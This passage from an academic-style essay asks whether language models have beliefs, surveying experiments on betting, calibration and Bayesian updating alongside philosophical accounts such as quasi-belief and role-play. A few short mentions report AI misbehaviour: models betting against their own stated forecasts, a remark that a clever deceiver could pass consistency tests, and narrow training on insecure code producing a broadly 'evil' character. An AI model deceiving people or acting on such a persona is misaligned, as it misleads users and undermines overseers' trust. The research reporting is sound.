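- Accept or decline a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

These three instructions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. A model whose choices depended heavily on the wording would respond to them differently.

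The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and included versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM.

### A number that has to act like a belief

Nobody observes the number, which Smolin and Wilder call *z*. They infer it from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the rest. This would be too easy if they allowed any connection between *z* and the answers, because the digits of a single decimal could simply list all sixteen answers in code. They therefore require each yes-or-no decision to follow a simple rule:

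logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

Here *a* = 1 means the model's answer is yes. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. The number α shifts the point at which the model's answers go from mostly no to mostly yes, and β determines how sharp the change is. The researchers estimate α and β from one set of cases and keep them fixed when predicting answers in new cases.

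Requiring β to be positive makes it reasonable to call *z* a degree of belief, because the model is then more likely to say yes the higher *z* is. If β were negative, a model would become less likely to screen patients as it became more certain that they were ill. Such a *z* might still help with prediction, but it would be odd to call it the model's belief that the patient is ill. If β were zero, *z* would make no difference to the decision. A second requirement, that the probabilities a model reports equal *z* on average, fixes the scale.

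In one game from the study, Alex knows that he is innocent and that two of the six other surviving players are werewolves, so before anyone says anything revealing, the chance that Jamie is a werewolf is one in three. Suppose that after some discussion a model in Alex's position has *z* = 0.30 for Jamie. It can take a bet that wins *r* points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses one point if not. If the probability that Jamie is a werewolf is *p*, the average gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). The last three columns show how often the model would accept the bet for three illustrative values of β, if it switched from declining to accepting at exactly the right threshold.

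| Points to win (*r*) | Accept above | Average gain at *z* = 0.30 | Accepts if β = 1 | Accepts if β = 5 | Accepts if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.1 | 46% | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | 20% | +0.5 | 63% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 10% | +2.0 | 79% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 19 | 5% | +5.0 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An agent that follows the payoffs exactly therefore accepts the bets at 4, 9 and 19 points and declines the one at 2. A real model's choices are partly random, and the lower β is, the less they depend on its beliefs.

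We can also infer a model's *z* from the bets it accepts and declines. If it accepts the last three and declines the first, its *z* is probably between 20% and 33%. We can then predict that it will give a probability in that range when asked, and that it will not vote against Jamie if told to do so only when the probability is at least a third.

### How good the predictions were

In the main test, the researchers inferred *z* from the three reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They scored the predictions partly by concordance, which is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (guessing would score 0.5). For example, if a model chose to screen one patient and not another, the predictions should have given the first patient a higher chance of being screened.

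For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Smolin and Wilder also tried using two hidden numbers instead of one, and more flexible curves instead of the simple rule, but neither detectably improved the predictions. They therefore found no sign of a second quantity, such as general caution, that varied from case to case and separately influenced the answers.

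The harder test was whether predictions would carry over to new situations. The researchers fitted a single α and β to decisions in two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted the rule to two domains and predicted decisions in the remaining one, then changed both framing and domain at once. For the best models, the predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. An observer who had learned how such a model bets on werewolves could therefore predict its medical decisions, after estimating its *z* from a few of its other answers about the patient.

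The observer might need only one answer. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For instance, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, a stated probability with a concordance of 0.87 would provide 0.37 of the 0.40 above chance, or about 92%.

The weaker models' decisions tended to rise and fall with *z*, but only loosely, and predictions about a new framing or domain were much less accurate. These models also failed to switch at the thresholds that the instructions implied. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent rule about probability. The researchers point out that this might be risk aversion rather than confusion. The framing made little difference to the strongest model's decisions.

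These results come from a better test of stability than a few questions about waffles, and they are more favourable to ascribing beliefs. They also suggest that the answer may differ between language models. By this measure, ascribed beliefs predict GPT-5.6 Terra's behaviour well and Gemma 3 4B's considerably less well.

### The model or the conversation

If a chatbot gives a 30% chance that Jamie is a werewolf, the belief might belong to the trained model or only to that conversation. Smolin and Wilder turned the question of which it is into one about prediction.

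They chose two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model reason about the question five separate times without giving a number, then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. Answers that followed the same reasoning tended to be similar, and differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation. One piece of reasoning might lead to answers around 25% and another to answers around 45%, although the evidence was the same. If beliefs belonged only to the trained model, the 25 answers about a case would vary in the same way whichever reasoning they followed.

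In a second experiment, they collected all sixteen outputs after each of twenty pieces of reasoning. A model's other answers after the same reasoning were usually better predictors of what it would do than its answers after different reasoning about the same case, and sometimes much better. But the answers after different reasoning still helped.

The trained model and the conversation therefore both matter. Schwitzgebel's two nursing robots had identical software but different beliefs*, because only one of them had seen somebody move the pills. Two conversations can differ even when the evidence is the same, because the reasoning tokens are sampled partly by chance. For settled facts, such as the capital of France, we can probably ignore this and speak of what the model believes. When the model reaches a judgement by working through a difficult case, it is safer to ascribe the belief to the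 conversation. The researchers did not vary the persona, so we can't tell from the experiment whether some beliefs belong to a persona.

### Bets against their own forecasts

An earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), had much less favourable results. The researchers asked seven models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then showed each model a market price for the same question and asked it to bet part of a $100 stake. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

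The right bet can be calculated from the probability the model has given. If a bettor gives an event probability *p* and the market gives it a lower probability *m*, then under one of the two goals the researchers set, the bettor should stake a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of their money on it. In the researchers' example, a bettor with $100 who puts the chance at 55.4% when the market price implies 45.4% should bet $18.30.

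At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own forecast favoured, and the GPT models bet against their own forecasts more often than not. Under the goal just described, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been. But most models could bet correctly on a fair coin when the market offered the wrong odds, so they were not simply unable to follow the instructions.

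Some of the difference from Smolin and Wilder arises because these models are mostly older or smaller, and coherence increases with capability. Finding the right side of a market is also a sensitive test, because a small change in a forecast can change which side is right. If a model's forecast is 47% in one conversation and 44% in the next, and the market price is 45.4%, it should switch sides.

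Random variation of that kind can't explain everything, however. At worst, it would make the choice of side no better than chance, and the GPT models did worse than chance. Each model also mostly bet on the same sides under both goals. Something systematic must therefore have pulled the bets away from the forecasts. The models may have tended to back whichever side was more likely according to the market price. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it when the market price implies 80%, and it is easy to get this wrong. Such a habit would not show up in a study where the models saw no market price.

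Pal and colleagues also tested how models respond when a user tells them their answer is wrong. A consistent model should stand by its confident answers more often than its less confident ones. On a scale from −1 (the reverse pattern) to +1 (perfect consistency), GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

On a set of factual questions, the small Llama model scored −0.89 when the researchers took its confidence from the probability it gave to the single token "T", for "true". This meant that it gave up its confident answers more readily than its unsure ones. When they instead asked each question 100 times and counted how often the answers agreed, it scored +0.64. The model's behaviour under challenge was the same in both calculations, and only the measure of confidence differed. The researchers accept that no single measure may capture a confidence that the model relies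 on, and that there may be no fixed confidence to capture. Inferring *z* from many answers is one way to avoid relying on a single measure, and how well *z* then predicts further answers is a test of whether the model has a fixed confidence.

### What a stated probability leaves out

Wilder had already worked on a different test with another group. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's stated probability includes all the information it uses to make a decision. For example, a model might give each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease but, when asked separately for a diagnosis, diagnose only some of them with it. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, the model's decisions contained information that its stated probability left out.

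This test needs no assumption about what the model wants. A cautious doctor and a bold one will diagnose different numbers of patients. But if the stated 30% sums up what they know about each case, neither should be able to tell which patients in the group are sick.

The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason a lot and one a little. The four medical tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers tried to predict who was ill, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from that probability and the model's decision. On average, adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with more reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with less, and 15% for Llama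 4 Scout. It helped much more with heart disease (16%) than with fever (2%).

A second test was whether decisions move towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. The positive β in Smolin and Wilder's rule is the simplest case of this. Decisions clearly moved this way in nine of the sixteen combinations. Six others were consistent with the pattern but did not establish it, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, decisions moved away from diagnosis as the stated probability rose.

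These results fit well with the later ones. A model might act on a definite degree of belief but report it imprecisely, for example by rounding both 27% and 33% to 30%. Its decisions would then reflect differences that were missing from its reports, and it would fail the first test. A stated probability can therefore provide over 90% of the available predictive performance without being a complete summary. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the test using the *z* they had inferred from all sixteen answers, the capable models' decisions contained little further information about the truth.

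Yamin and colleagues say that a model that passed both tests would behave exactly like some roughly rational agent who held the stated belief. They caution that this would not prove the model held the belief, and that a sufficiently clever deceiver could pass too.

### Acting on beliefs and changing them

Several other studies report that language models are incoherent because they don't revise their beliefs as they should. Bayes' theorem says how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease. It also says that a certain test result occurs in 80% of people who have the disease and 20% of people who don't. After seeing that result, it should give a probability of

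(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 63%.

If it says 85%, its answers don't fit together, whatever is actually wrong with the patient.

Pal and colleagues ran a test like this with records of people screened for diabetes, revealing some of the measurements first and the rest later. The typical gap between a model's revised probability and the one its own answers implied ranged from 24 percentage points (for Llama) to 50 (for Gemini 2.5 Flash). For every model except GPT-4o, the probabilities predicted the diagnosis less well after the model had seen all the measurements than before.

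Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured a similar difference, which they call the information processing gap. They compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian changes of belief, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often worked better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models must be partly wrong about how evidence relates to the world. Someone who overestimates the accuracy of a medical test, for example, will do better by not fully trusting their own figures. Departing from Bayes' theorem may therefore be a sensible response to having some false beliefs, so it is a poor reason to deny that a model has beliefs.

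The models in the diabetes test had to reply with a single letter, but how much a model reasons before answering makes a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning. Without it, they went badly wrong after a few pieces of evidence, but with it they came close to the exact Bayesian answer on problems about invented proteins, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent through ten answers in a game of twenty questions. Larger and more capable models also seem to revise their beliefs more consistently, according to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that belief revision that starts out nearly Bayesian gets worse over a long series of exchanges.

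Filbry and colleagues also got a result that seems to contradict Smolin and Wilder's. They asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film getting a review score of at least 90% and the same film getting at least 95%. The second can't be more likely than the first. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the models' answers broke basic rules of this kind in more than half of the scenarios, for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked about the related events in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of thirty.

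Smolin and Wilder also used separate prompts and found a great deal of coherence. But a violation of a probability rule counts however small it is. A model that gives 22% to the first event and 24% to the second has broken the rule, although it would accept and decline nearly all the same bets as a model that gave 23% to both. Smolin and Wilder allow for noise of this size and test whether anything predictable remains.

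Most of the findings don't conflict, because a model can act on its beliefs even if it doesn't change them correctly. Gullible people change their minds too easily, but we can still predict what they will do from what they currently believe. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models' stated beliefs corresponded well to what they selected, even though the same models overreacted to new data. The betting results are the exception because they concern acting on beliefs, and nobody has shown whether today's best models would do better in the same market.

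This limits how we can use belief ascriptions. If we know that a capable model gives Jamie a 30% chance of being a werewolf, we can predict its next vote fairly well, but we can predict less reliably what it will believe after another hour of discussion.

### Why looking inside still needs behaviour

All of these studies rely on what models output. Researchers can also read every number in a network, but Friedman and Duede argue that looking for beliefs there can't succeed unless behaviour guides the search.

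Researchers who look for beliefs inside a network usually start with a list of things that beliefs do, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, and look for an inner state that does them. Friedman and Duede mainly object that different kinds of state can satisfy the same list. A state that seems to mark truth may track something else, as Herrmann and Levinstein warned, or it may be an acceptance rather than a belief. Or the model may be fragmented, believing different things in different settings, which a probe trained on a single set of sentences would miss. What researchers find also depends on the categories they use. In the model trained on Othello moves, looking for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from looking for "my" and "your" squares.

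To tell these possibilities apart, we have to see what the system does when its circumstances change. The philosophers suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the wording of prompts, the tools it has, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use.

The argument comes from a debate in neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues warned in 2017 against studying circuits without studying behaviour. One of their examples is a fish that senses its surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had been studying its brain by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produces small, local ones. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

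This is a good argument against treating a successful probe as proof of belief, but it does not show that belief is nothing more than behaviour, and Friedman and Duede don't claim that it does. Functionalists can accept the whole argument, because part of a belief's causal role is its effect on what the believer does. Friedman and Duede think work on the insides of networks is worthwhile, and they are willing to leave open whether language models have mental states at all.

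Smolin and Wilder likewise see their method as a way to specify what to look for inside a model. One could search for an inner state that rises and falls with *z*, alter it, and check whether all sixteen outputs change together. Their data may also help separate belief from acceptance. If a model treated "Jamie is a werewolf" as true only when the stakes made that convenient, a single number should not predict its bets at both 2 points and 19. But the stakes were only points described in a prompt, so a model might behave differently when its decisions have real consequences. The tests also covered only single decisions, not long projects in which an agent has to act on the same belief many times.

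### What a sceptic can accept

A positive result in these experiments means that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a model. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that they are evidence of belief. The sceptic could point to a hospital's risk calculator, which works out one score for each patient and compares it with whatever threshold the doctor enters. That score predicts the calculator's output at every threshold, but hardly anyone would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill.

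A defender of belief can treat the calculator like the thermostat, because a plain description predicts its behaviour as well as ascribing beliefs does. A plain description doesn't do as well at predicting how a language model will vote in Werewolf. For a pure interpretivist, the results for the most capable models are therefore direct evidence that these models have beliefs about patients and about the werewolves in the game. A representationalist will still want to know which inner state is responsible. Someone who agrees with Schwitzgebel that belief involves experience will say that Smolin and Wilder have measured belief* very well, but not that they have measured belief.

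## Quasi-belief and other ways to qualify the word

The asterisk in belief* lets people discuss what a chatbot will do without settling whether it really believes anything. Philosophers have proposed other ways of doing this, and some think we can simply say "believes".

### Quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who think a new being has gradually emerged from their conversations with a chatbot. They often give it a name, say that it has beliefs and projects of its own, and worry about its future. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what these people are talking to and answers that it is at least a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

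An interpretivist could say that such a chatbot has real beliefs, because ascribing beliefs makes good sense of its behaviour. But most philosophers, as Chalmers points out, don't think that interpretable behaviour is enough for belief. He therefore applies the interpretivist's definition to a new word. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour is interpretable as that of a believer, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. The blogger Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his remark that this is "exactly the same as interpretivism's definition of belief". But an interpretivist offers the definition as a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" will mean, so showing that belief is something else would not refute him.

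Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. If a chatbot quasi-believes that a certain solution to a puzzle would help the user most, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, it will give that solution unless something interferes. A system can lack quasi-beliefs, for example if it constantly contradicts itself. Chalmers thinks today's models are consistent enough to have a great many quasi-beliefs, though not on every subject.

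Chalmers ascribes quasi-beliefs to a conversation, or "thread", and not to the trained model. A thread is a series of runs of one or more models in which each run takes over the conversation so far. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he rejects the model because it is an abstract object, does not change as a conversation goes on, and behaves too differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive replies may come from machines in New York, Texas and California, each of which serves many users. Chalmers's view only partly fits Smolin and Wilder's findings, since both the trained model and the conversation mattered in their experiments.

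### How quasi-belief differs from belief*

| | Belief* | Quasi-belief |
|---|---|---|
| **What defines it** | A believer's behavioural dispositions, with cognitive dispositions definable from them | Behaviour that is interpretable as a believer's |
| **Source of the definition** | Schwitzgebel's account of belief, minus experience | Interpretivism's account of belief, unchanged |
| **What the term leaves open** | Whether the system is conscious | Whether the system is conscious, and what real belief requires |
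| **What its inventor says about real belief** | A system without experience is at best an in-between believer | Quasi-interpretivism takes no position |

The terms belief* and quasi-belief will usually apply to the same systems. A chatbot that consistently says and infers the right things about Paris both believes* and quasi-believes that Paris is the capital of France, and neither term implies that the chatbot is conscious. But Schwitzgebel's contrast between belief* and belief depends on his view that experience is part of belief, so a representationalist who thinks that an inner representation matters and experience doesn't will find the contrast misplaced. They can still talk about quasi-beliefs without disagreeing with Chalmers.

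Chalmers avoids the charge of behaviourist instrumentalism, while Schwitzgebel accepts it for belief* but denies it for belief. Quasi-belief is behaviourist by definition, because it depends only on how a system's behaviour can be interpreted. Whether it is also instrumentalist depends on what makes a scheme of interpretation appropriate. It is instrumentalist if the scheme only has to be useful, but a scheme like Davidson's must meet other standards. In either case, the definition of quasi-belief implies nothing about belief itself.

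### The vacuum cleaner's quasi-beliefs

Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map can be interpreted as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover all of it. Congdon thinks this makes the term too weak to be interesting. By the same standard, ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about whoever is typing, yet to Congdon the difference between ELIZA and a modern chatbot doesn't feel like a matter of degree.

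However, a neutral term can't require much of the systems it applies to. People who disagree about whether a chatbot has beliefs often disagree about what belief requires besides behaviour, such as experience or a certain kind of inner representation. If Chalmers had made one of these a requirement for quasi-belief, anyone who doubted that chatbots met it would also doubt that they had quasi-beliefs, and the same disagreement would return. We can still distinguish between systems by the range of their quasi-beliefs and how they use them. The vacuum cleaner's quasi-beliefs are all about one flat and affect only its route across the floor, whereas a language model has quasi-beliefs about almost everything people write about and can combine them.

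The drawback is that we can infer little from an ascription of quasi-belief alone. It doesn't follow, for example, that a system can lie or that things can go badly for it. Whether a system has quasi-beliefs also depends on which scheme of interpretation we use. Dennett would require that we predict the vacuum cleaner's behaviour better by ascribing beliefs to it than by simply describing its routine. Chalmers counts the vacuum cleaner, so his standard is apparently less demanding. The vacuum cleaner doesn't meet the stricter standard for belief*, because it never tells anyone about the flat and uses the flat's shape only to work out where to go next.

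Congdon also objects that a single prompt, such as an instruction to act as a villain, can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, and doubts that anything so easily reversed is a psychological state. But a villain's speech is poor evidence that the quasi-beliefs have changed. It is usually better to interpret the chatbot as quasi-believing that the user wants a villain's speech, as we would with an actor. We can check this by telling it to drop the role and asking whether what it said was true. The objection is stronger if the chatbot can't drop the role, or if nobody asked it to play one.

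### From "may not be" to "is not"

Under Chalmers's definition, a quasi-belief can also be a real belief, although the prefix "quasi-" often implies otherwise (a quasi-judicial body is not a court). If Ann believes that it is raining, and her behaviour is interpretable as that of someone who believes it, then she also quasi-believes it. Similarly, the abstract of a lecture that Chalmers gave in May 2026 describes language models as "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves room for them to be real agents too.

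Someone who says that a model has quasi-beliefs may therefore mean that it behaves like a believer, whether or not it is one. The claim that it has *only* quasi-beliefs needs an argument beyond the definition, but the two claims are easily confused. Congdon writes that we must eventually determine whether a language model has "a quasi-belief or an actual belief", as if it could not have both. Chalmers sets aside the question of whether it *also* has a belief. The same confusion can arise with belief*, although anyone who accepts Schwitzgebel's theory and is sure that a system has no experiences may properly conclude that it doesn't fully believe.

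A second danger is that the prefix "quasi-" makes a strange state sound like a weaker version of a familiar one. If a colleague believes that A is B, we assume they also believe that B is A, but a language model may state the first and fail to state the second. The models that Pal and colleagues tested sometimes gave a forecast and then bet against it. We can tell from the prefix that some of our usual expectations may fail, but not which ones. It might be better to describe what a model's apparent belief does and does not lead to in each kind of situation.

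This is a good reason to add detail to an ascription when the detail matters. We still need short ascriptions, because nobody could list all these connections every time they said that a coding agent thinks it is writing for Linux. And leaving out the prefix would give readers even less warning.

### Shanahan's caution

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, advised people to be careful about using the word "belief" without qualification. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argued that the better the models become at imitating human language, the more likely we are to see them as more human-like than they are, and that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make this worse. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that he had meant to remind readers how differently these systems work from humans, not to take a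 metaphysical position on belief.

Shanahan's example is a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person asked about it can look inside and change what they say and do because of what they find. He regards situations like this as the original setting for the word "belief". A simple chatbot can't go and look, so although it is natural to speak loosely of its beliefs, we should remember how much of that setting is missing. He adds that the need for caution gradually lessens as developers give a system more abilities. A nursing robot that finds the drawer empty and stops saying that the pills are there comes close to the pot example.

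Shanahan avoids the charge because he makes no claim about what belief is. A behaviourist could accept much of his advice, since it depends largely on what a system can do.

### Chatbots as role-players

In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say what the character believes, as we do with Hamlet, without saying that the machine believes it. Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, finds this especially helpful when a chatbot makes claims about a body or feelings that it almost certainly lacks. For example, when Anthropic put a version of its Claude model in charge of a vending machine business, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

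Shevlin also considers a stronger view, on which chatbots are "mere roleplayers" with no mental states, though Shanahan and his colleagues were careful not to go this far. This stronger view accepts the instrumentalist half of the charge for chatbots, because it treats talk of their beliefs as useful but false. It rejects the behaviourist half, because it allows that something can behave like a believer without being one.

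Shevlin has two objections to this view. First, users may not be able to keep it in mind. Companies often design companion chatbots to use emotional language and build a relationship, so the user has to keep resisting the impression that the product is meant to give. Second, playing a role normally takes an actor with real beliefs and intentions. An angry character in an improvised scene sounds angry because the actor intends him to, and it is unclear what in a chatbot corresponds to the actor.

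One answer is that nothing does. In the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, each player adds to a picture or story while seeing only a fragment of what the others have done. The result usually makes sense, although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks the comparison suits models that haven't had assistant training, which drift from one voice to another. It fits assistants less well, because they can maintain one character while they search the web, take in what they find and work with other agents.

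I think the second objection succeeds against anyone who hoped that talk of role-play would explain the behaviour by itself.

 

Something has to work out what the character would say next, and it needs information about the character and the world to do so. But we still have to ask whether this player has beliefs, just as we first asked about the character.

The role-play account has also changed. In the early version Beckmann and Butlin describe, a model could play a wide range of short-lived characters. In the newer version, later training and standing instructions shape one default character, the helpful assistant, and the model normally works by predicting what this character would do. Researchers have found directions in networks' activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to character traits. They have also found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure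 code, can make it behave like a broadly "evil" character on unrelated subjects. Nobody has asked such a model to play a villain, so obedience to a request can't explain its behaviour, and its quasi-beliefs or quasi-desires may have changed.

The more stable a chatbot's default character is, the less it means to say that the chatbot is only playing it. If a person played the same character with everyone they ever met, we would struggle to say how they differed from someone who really had that character.

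### Chatbot talk as make-believe

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) starts from a puzzle about meaning. According to most theories, words mean something only if the speaker has certain intentions, follows conventions, or has the right causal connection with what the words name. Mallory thinks current chatbots meet none of these conditions, so their outputs are literally meaningless. Yet someone who asks a phone's assistant for the capital of Burkina Faso and is told "Ouagadougou" learns something.

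Mallory's solution uses Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which real objects serve as props that determine what the players should imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, even if nobody grew the banana for that purpose. We sometimes play such games to learn about the real world. If someone tells us to picture Italy as a boot with Crotone on its arch, we learn roughly where Crotone is. In the same way, we imagine that the assistant has answered our question, and we learn a fact because its outputs are reliable. We could play a similar game with a Ouija board, but we would learn nothing about the world from its answers.

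This also gives Mallory a kinder explanation of why Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded. Mallory points out that if she had taken the program for an intelligent being, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might also have worried about switching it off at night. She was more probably like someone who cries at a play, and didn't want a colleague watching while she typed about personal matters.

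Mallory rejects the charge because, on this view, people who say what a chatbot thinks are not literally ascribing a belief to it. The view also avoids the problem that Toon's fictionalism about human minds faces, because Mallory accepts that users really believe some things and only pretend that others are true.

Mallory limits the theory to the chatbots of the time and accepts that some users are deluded. The main argument for it is that make-believe is more plausible than delusion on a huge scale. But a user could also literally believe that a chatbot knows the capital of Burkina Faso without taking it for a person or a new form of life, much as we think a dog knows where its bone is. Somebody who checks whether a coding agent has noticed a changed file does not seem to be pretending.

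### Saying "believes" without a qualifier

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend "modest inflationism" in *Deflating Deflationism*. They take people's readiness to ascribe mental states to language models as evidence that some of the ascriptions are right, though further evidence could overturn this conclusion. They then examine two common attempts to overturn it.

The first attempt is to show that a model's abilities break down when the task changes. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but can only guess on everyone else's probably hasn't learned arithmetic. Critics have often cited models that miscounted the r's in "strawberry". But a model may receive this word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The second attempt is to say that the model was only trained to predict the next token. Grzankowski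 and colleagues reply that this explanation can be compatible with one in terms of beliefs, just as an explanation of human behaviour in terms of brain cells can be.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may ascribe states that require relatively little, such as beliefs and desires, but should be more careful about conscious experience. One undemanding account is Fodor's, on which a belief is an inner state with the right content and causal role. They don't claim that this account fully describes human belief. They call the state it describes an "F-belief" and argue that a model with F-beliefs has something genuinely mental. They consider the objection that this is trivial, because anything with F-beliefs has beliefs if "belief" just means F-belief. They reply that Fodor's conditions aren't arbitrary, because they pick out a real mental kind that requires less than full human belief.

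That answer needs evidence. Posłajko doubts that even human beliefs form a natural kind, and nobody has yet shown that a language model has inner states that meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. "F-belief" is also a qualified word, but it is more demanding than "quasi-belief", because no amount of suitable behaviour guarantees the inner state. A modest inflationist who holds this version rejects the charge, because behaviour and usefulness are only evidence for an ascription, which could still be false.

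Shevlin, who co-wrote that paper, develops a similar view on which language models may be "minimal cognitive agents". He distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a mind works inside, from "shallow" ones. Some people report little or no mental imagery, yet they can solve puzzles that others solve by picturing an object rotating. We say that they solve them without imagery, rather than with another kind of imagery, so imagery is a fairly deep concept. Shevlin thinks belief is shallower, because we usually ascribe it from stable patterns of behaviour.

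He also suggests that we stop treating belief as all or nothing. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this into their wider picture of the world, for example by working out who did it and why. Their state resembles belief only in some ways. We could describe a chatbot's states similarly, by how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine in reasoning and how much emotion goes with them. A chess computer would do badly on the second measure, since its "beliefs" are useless outside the game. Such a profile deals with the worry about hidden differences better than a prefix does, because it shows where the differences are.

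Shevlin comes close to accepting the charge of behaviourism, since he gives behaviour much more weight than inner mechanisms, but he doesn't say that belief is nothing more than behaviour. He avoids the charge of instrumentalism by leaving open whether human and machine beliefs belong to one scientific kind. One kind could include different mechanisms. Biologists can study vision in both vertebrates and insects, for example, although the two detect light by different mechanisms.

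Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". The part of their argument about belief is short.

1. ChatGPT understands users who ask it to name the French capital, and it answers them correctly. It does the same with many other questions.
2. Anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
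3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. ChatGPT therefore has beliefs.

Similar steps lead from answering to acting, from acting to having intentions, and from intentions to goals. Cappelen and Dever need these steps only to be reasonable inferences, and don't insist that they follow from the nature of the mental states. They leave consciousness out of the discussion.

Cappelen and Dever reject the charges of instrumentalism and behaviourism. They think that ChatGPT really has beliefs, whether or not it is useful to say so. Their first premise does not describe behaviour in the behaviourist's sense, because "understands" is already a mental word. A sceptic will object to this premise, because saying that ChatGPT answers a question, and not merely that it emits tokens that we read as an answer, seems to assume that it has a mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that we begin in the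 same way with people, whose minds we discover without scanning their brains or first choosing a theory of mind.

This is a fair account of where we start, but Block's lookup table would also appear to understand and answer questions. Cappelen and Dever say that their conclusions don't depend on how ChatGPT works inside. They also allow that strong contrary evidence could defeat an inference from an action to an intention behind it. If finding a giant table inside the machine would be such evidence, then its inner workings matter after all. If it would not, they have to credit the table with beliefs, as a behaviourist does.

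## Whether the distinction answers the charge

Cappelen and Dever say that ChatGPT has beliefs, so they must answer the charge of behaviourism directly. Schwitzgebel ascribes only belief* to such systems, and accepts that the charge applies to belief*. His answer therefore works only if belief involves something more than belief*. On his account, belief also involves conscious experience.

### Whether belief needs experience

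Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that belief does not need experience. They call Schwitzgebel's account "wide" dispositionalism because it includes dispositions to have experiences, and contrast it with "narrow" accounts, which leave these out. Robert Stalnaker's account is narrow because it defines desire and belief by dispositions to act, without reference to how anything feels. According to Stalnaker, to want to stay dry is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to keep you dry if your beliefs were true. To believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were raining and your other beliefs were true.

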